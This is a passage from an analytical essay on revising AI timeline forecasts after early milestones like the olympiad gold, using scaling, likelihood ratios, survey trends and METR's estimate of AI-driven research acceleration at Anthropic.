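Forecasters underestimated test scores two years ahead, but that error alone does not give a date for transformative AI. Few surveys asked about transformative AI directly, so this section has to use forecasts of HLMI or of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work) instead. There are several ways to revise those forecasts when a milestone arrives early. Depending on the method, the olympiad gold medal can make the forecast date for HLMI thirty years earlier or leave it unchanged.

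### Scaling the dates

The crudest method assumes that forecasters were wrong by the same factor about everything. The gold medal came 2.7 years after the XPT closed. If the second-hand figures for the XPT's medians are right, that is 0.22 of the wait that superforecasters expected and 0.36 of the wait that experts expected. Call this ratio *r*, the date of the forecast *t₀* and its median *m*. The scaled date is then

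$$T'=t_0+r\,(m-t_0)$$

The 2022 ESPAI put HLMI in 2060, about 37.5 years away. Scaling reduces the wait to 8.3 or 13.5 years, which puts HLMI in about 2031 or 2036. Other milestones give very different answers:

| Milestone | Share of the expected wait | HLMI forecast to be scaled | Scaled date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, XPT superforecasters | 0.22 | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2031 |
| Olympiad gold, XPT experts | 0.36 | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2036 |
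| Long-standing mathematics problem, 2023 survey | 0.11 | 2047 (2023 survey) | mid-2026 |
| Folding laundry, 2016 survey | at least 1.8 | 2061 (2016 survey) | 2097 or later |

The mid-2026 date has already passed without HLMI. The last two rows are also the fairer test, because they apply researchers' errors to HLMI forecasts from the same survey, while the first two apply XPT participants' errors to forecasts by a different group.

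The assumption that fails is that one ratio fits every task. It fails especially badly for HLMI, which covers *every* task and therefore arrives only with the slowest one:

$$T_{\text{HLMI}}=\max(T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n)$$

If wiring a house is the last task AI masters, AI could master mathematics twenty years earlier than forecast without bringing HLMI forward. The exception is a skill that speeds up progress on the other tasks, and AI research is the obvious candidate.

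Even if forecasts of transformative AI share the error in the milestone forecasts, there are two ways to correct for it. The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was about ten years too late. Subtracting ten years from a forecast of 2060 gives 2050, while shortening the predicted wait by the same proportion as for the medal gives 2031. One medal can't show which correction is right.

Truncation makes the ratio too small as well. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated group whose milestones all had medians ten years away, the milestones reached in the first four years arrived 8.1 years before their medians on average, or after 19% of the expected wait. Scaling the group's remaining forecasts by that ratio would shorten them by about four fifths, even though they needed no correction.

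### Treating a milestone as evidence

Christiano did something more careful. In 2022, before anyone knew the result, he wrote down how much an olympiad gold would change his mind. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% "or something like that". In odds, the change is

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75}=2$$

This is the *likelihood ratio*. It means he considered an AI gold twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2040 as in a world that doesn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, the two probabilities work out to 12.8% and 6.4%, respectively.

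The same numbers show what he should have done if no AI had won. His 25% would have dropped only to 23.7%, because he expected no gold in either world. Weighting the two possible results by their probabilities gives back the number he started with:

$$0.08\times 40\%+0.92\times 23.7\%\approx 25\%$$

He also wrote that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025. He didn't give a number for that case. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise his estimate to 33%.

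A gold medal would also have raised his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that it would mean progress depended on engineering effort rather than on models improving smoothly as they got larger. That reasoning fits AlphaProof, a system built for proofs, better than the general-purpose language models that won gold.

It is tempting to repeat the calculation for each new milestone. Five milestones with a likelihood ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 32 and turn 25% into 91%. But that is valid only if the milestones are independent. If each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, *n* equally surprising milestones are worth roughly

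$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones:

| Milestones | Correlation | Worth this many independent milestones | Combined likelihood ratio | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 32 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 45% |

The correlations are illustrative, but they show how much the probability depends on the correlation between errors in long-range AI forecasts, which nobody has measured. The probability could be nearly 100% or less than 50%, depending on that correlation.

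Sometimes two milestones clearly have a common cause. After language models won gold in mathematics in July 2025, few people following the field would have been very surprised by gold in programming a month later. Suppose that, after the mathematics result, the programming gold had a 90% chance in worlds with transformative AI by 2040 and an 85% chance in other worlds. The second medal would then raise a 40% forecast of transformative AI by 2040 to only about 41%.

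The same calculation must include missed milestones. Suppose the continued lack of a fast laundry-folding robot is 0.8 times as likely in worlds with transformative AI by 2040 as in worlds without it. That lowers a 40% forecast of transformative AI by 2040 back to 35%. Forecasters who update on every milestone met but ignore the missed ones will end up with dates that are too early, even if they handle the correlations between milestones perfectly.

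A likelihood ratio also depends on why somebody expected transformative AI to arrive late. Epoch AI points out that some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but don't think the scores are strong evidence of progress towards HLMI. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. For someone with his view, rapid progress on tests is likely whether transformative AI is near or far, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The medal should change the forecasts of people who had expected AI to be bad at mathematics much more than it changes his.

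### Copying the accurate forecasters

Another approach is to find out who predicted the milestones best and adopt their long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, tried to test this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks, including extinction. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

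This result means that nobody can use the tournament to claim that the most accurate forecasters expected more danger, or less. Short-run skill could still be useful for long-run questions, because even if all 169 participants are in the comparison, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.15 to reach significance. The accuracy score is also noisy and covers hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The long-run questions were mainly about risk, and a person can expect transformative AI soon and think it will be safe.

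One could weight forecasters by their accuracy on AI questions alone. Suppose a reader began by trusting the XPT's superforecasters and domain experts equally. The experts gave the olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, so Bayes' rule would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 79%. The experts also gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The new weights would raise the reader's combined forecast on that question from 5% to 7.3%.

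The change is small given how lopsided the result was. Reweighting cannot raise the answer above 9%, because it only shifts weight among the forecasts people made. If both groups were badly wrong about AGI, giving more weight to the less wrong one would not be enough to correct the error.

The 2025 survey doesn't help much either, because respondents who gave early HLMI dates had forecast about as well as those who gave late ones. The XPT's 2030 questions will allow a better test. When they resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

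### What current forecasts already include

Someone who reads a forecast made last month shouldn't move it earlier because of a medal won last year. The forecasters knew about the medal. If they responded sensibly, today's probability *Pₜ* equals the average of what they expect to say later:

$$P_t=\mathbb{E}_t[P_{t+1}]$$

This generalizes Christiano's calculation, in which the two possible updates averaged out at 25%. A reader who wants to update further than the forecasters did needs a reason to think that they still underestimate the pace of progress.

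A forecast already reflects the results known when it was made. The latest ESPAI came out in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, after the olympiad silver and before the gold. If a reader starts from its median HLMI date of 2042, assumes a constant yearly chance and applies Christiano's likelihood ratio of 2 to HLMI by 2042, the probability of HLMI by then rises from 50% to 67%, and the median moves to 2036 or 2037. A ratio of 1.5 gives about 2038. A yearly chance that varied would give different dates, but four to six years is a reasonable estimate of how much earlier the gold could make that survey's median. The gold should not change a forecast from late 2026, which would already reflect it.

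thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, applied this reasoning to METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He made only minor changes, since he had already made the major ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He adds that anyone making a major update in response had probably made a mistake earlier. That is too strong. If a calibrated forecaster gives something a 4% chance and it happens, a large update is exactly what should follow. Large updates are a sign of error when they keep going the same way, because the forecaster could have seen the next one coming.

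The ESPAI's HLMI date has moved earlier in all three repeat surveys. If each direction were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight. A calibrated forecaster's median also tends to get later while an event fails to arrive, which makes the pattern a little more suspicious. But the first move was only a year or two, and the largest followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the surveys mostly reflect one big surprise.

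Extrapolating such moves confuses the speed at which people correct a forecast with the speed of AI progress. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it kept moving at that rate, it would coincide with the current date in early 2028, but that is not evidence that HLMI will arrive then.

Some forecasters have found and fixed specific errors. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the old trend. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts have been more accurate since. Readers who adjust these newer forecasts for his old bias would be correcting for it twice.

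### How the researchers and panels moved

Researchers now expect transformative AI considerably sooner than they did before. The table combines figures from AI Impacts, Portfolio and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | not compared |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
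| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 forecast for HLMI, which makes no practical difference. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that fitting and combining respondents' curves involves judgement, which could easily account for a gap of a year or two.

The forecast date for automating every occupation, 2098, is still 56 years later than the one for HLMI, but the expected waits for both have fallen by about half. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the wait for full automation fell from about 141 years to 73, and the wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 17. Respondents seem to have shortened both waits by a similar factor without resolving the contradiction between the two dates. The 2098 date is therefore poor evidence that they hold a considered belief that employers will take half a century to adopt capable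 machines.

The survey may also miss people who would give earlier dates. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began only in 2025, so it has no forecasts from 2022 for comparison. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do, and expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

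Metaculus users didn't all move earlier either. Their median for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026.

Alexander, for example, defers only partly to other forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly follows the AI Futures Project's later forecasts rather than the dates in *AI 2027*, and prefers Eli Lifland's dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

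### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often than any other forecaster discussed here, and in both directions. After *AI 2027* was published, several of its authors moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved theirs earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In three months, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

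They gave several reasons, including a new version of METR's task-length measure and new models that had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The lower requirement may well be right, but it is a judgement about how much capability is enough, which the task-length trend can't settle.

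They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automation sooner than they do. They argue that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be some evidence for it. The evidence is weak because many other researchers at the companies expect it later.

By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human research team working without AI. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues said they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would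 follow before 2028.

The biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerns whether AI is speeding up its own development, the one skill that could bring forward the slow tasks as well as the fast ones, whereas a gold medal shows that AI can do one more thing.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main calculation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Taken as a share of the growth factor, the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives

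$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$$

which matches the AI Futures Project's figure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. With 1.4 in place of 2, the part due to AI would be about 1.3. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would hardly be a surprise.

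Much of the acceleration is also visible only inside Anthropic. According to thezvi, one can still argue from the public models alone that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models rule that out. But METR states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts of METR's own. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

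Lifland and colleagues turned the estimate into dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
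| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but most extend the same recent acceleration at the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The employees' estimates are especially doubtful. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while measured progress only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

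The earliest date also relies on the measured 1.7 without adjusting it for noise. When a noisy measurement gives a result that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance, the best estimate usually lies between the measurement and the forecast. Suppose the forecast had a median of 1.3, and treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval for the total speed-up. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate of the part due to AI is only about 1.4. The group can reply that its model was wrong and deserves less trust. That is quite possible, but then forecasters shouldn't put much weight on the February 2027 date, which came from the same model.

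Other forecasters had also considered a large speed-up unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. Going from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.5, not much larger than Christiano's for a school mathematics contest. The speed-up in the study is a tripling of pace, which is the top of METR's range, although METR used a later baseline and studied only one company.

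### Test scores, usefulness and revenue

The argument for earlier dates doesn't depend on METR's estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that if the length of task AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, at least one of three things must be true: AI can reach the top of these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the pace will slow a great deal in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

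People who expect later dates mostly choose the first. Recent results give them some support, because AI has since reached the top of FrontierMath but still can't be trusted to plan a wedding. Transformative AI must, by definition, change the world as well as pass tests, and AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

Adoption could take years after the technology works. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and shortens that period because AI has spread faster so far. A capable AI could also do much of the work of installing itself, while regulation could delay adoption.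 Adding ten years to his AGI median of 2034 puts widespread use in the mid-2040s, although adding medians gives only a rough estimate.

Revenue is the best evidence against the view that AI is impressive but not very useful, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. AI companies' sales at the end of 2025 were nearly double the forecast of a group that already expected rapid progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion about nine months after its release. If usefulness lagged far behind test scores, revenue forecasts should have been too high, but they were more often too low.

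Revenue is still weak evidence about tasks that AI can't do yet. Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, so both sides would expect a programming tool to sell well. The total is also small next to the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, roughly a thousandth of world output. That revenue would reach a tenth of today's output in a little over four years if it tripled every year, or in nearly seven if it doubled. Either would be an extraordinary change and would require AI companies to sell far more than help with code.
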